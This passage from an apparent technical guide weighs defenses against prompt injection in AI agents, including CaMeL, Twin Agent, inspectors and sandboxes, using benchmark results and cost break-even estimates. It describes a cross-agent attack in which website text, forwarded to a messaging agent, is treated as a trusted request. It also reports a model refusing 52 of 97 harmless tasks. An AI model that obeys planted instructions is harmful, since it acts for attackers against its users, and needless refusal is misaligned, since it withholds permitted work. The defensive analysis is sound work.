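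The losses are also uncertain. Each AssetOpsBench figure comes from 112 tasks, so GPT-5.5's 5.4-point drop could be due to chance. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless MultiAgentDojo tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembles a security test. On the other 45, its score fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had committed to a program before seeing the data. If a tool's result shows that another step is needed, an ordinary agent can add it, while CaMeL can follow only the branches it already has. This suggests that CaMeL suits routine work with predictable steps, such as filing invoices, better than open-ended investigation.

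The few attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. A coordinating agent put text from a website into its instruction to a messaging agent, whose planner then treated the attacker's words as a trusted request. When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded. Task completion on AssetOpsBench changed little for the two strongest models but fell another 16 points for GPT-4.1.

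#### A looser separation

Hu and colleagues tried to keep more of the agent's flexibility with Twin Agent, which lets the part that reads untrusted text send short hints to the part that acts. On AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the unprotected agent completed 61.9% of tasks, and 41.5% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL completed 30.9% of tasks and stopped every attack. Twin Agent completed 62.9%, and 0.1% of attacks succeeded.

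The comparison is slightly unfair to CaMeL, because Hu and colleagues cut its retries from ten to three to save computation. They put its usual score at about 35%, which is still far behind. Twin Agent's average also doesn't show that task completion in the messaging app Slack fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. Nor does Twin Agent guarantee protection, since the stronger attack described earlier succeeded 4.7% of the time.

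Twin Agent costs about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent on programming tasks. In the invented workload, at 57 cents per task, doubling the bill would add $57,000. If that stopped all 20 attacks, it would break even at about $2,850 per attack. CaMeL's cost comes mainly from lost work. Losing 5.4% of tasks, as GPT-5.5 did, would cost $10,800 at $2 each, for a break-even of $540 per attack. Losing 21.4%, as Fable 5 did, would raise the break-even to about $2,140. An unfinished task usually costs more than $2, so both CaMeL figures are low estimates.

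A single inspector with different evidence broke even at $130. These designs therefore make the most sense when one successful attack would be very expensive, or when attackers can keep trying until they find an attack every inspector misses.

### Choosing the next purchase

The table assumes that the operator has already removed unnecessary permissions and fixed the sandbox boundary. When several rows apply, the break-even calculation can rank them.

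| Condition | Best next spend | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent often follows planted instructions | A stronger model, or CaMeL if the work has predictable steps | Result: in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL and 0.5% with it. None succeeded against GPT-5.5. |
| The agent resists planted instructions but runs scripts that users name | A check with its own evidence before each script runs | Result for the weakness: on APEX-Harm, GPT-6 Astra failed in none of 120 runs with planted attacks and in 51 of 60 with requested scripts. Inference for the remedy. |
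| Scripts are readable source code | A compulsory reading before the first run, by the agent or a cheap inspector | Inference from APEX-Harm, where readable scripts had the lowest attack success rate or tied for it. |
| Scripts are compiled | A sandbox with no network access, then an inspector that can decompile or test the file | Inference: a text-only inspector has nothing useful to read. |
| The harm is reversible | Holding back changes while a slower check runs | Result: in 11 tests of YoloFS with hidden damage, the agent undid the changes or the filesystem held them for the user. |
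| The harm is irreversible and expensive | A second inspector with different evidence on risky actions, with any flag blocking | Inference from the worked example, where the second inspector broke even at $590 before any selection. |
| Attacks are rare | Fixed limits, then a cascade | Inference: with a tenth as many attacks, the second inspector's break-even rises to about $5,900. |
| Attacks are frequent, or attackers can retry | Stricter separation of untrusted content from actions | Inference: repeated attempts eventually find an inspector's mistakes, but can't add actions to a fixed plan. |
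| Delay is expensive | Narrow rules that let safe work run unreviewed, and a quick first stage | Result: 93% of actions in the sample from Trębacz and colleagues needed no review, and auto mode's first stage sent only 8.5% of harmless calls on for reasoning. |
| Delay is cheap, as in overnight jobs | Inspectors that open every imported file and run scripts in a sealed copy | Inference, with some support from OpenAI's code reviewer, which improved when it could run code. |
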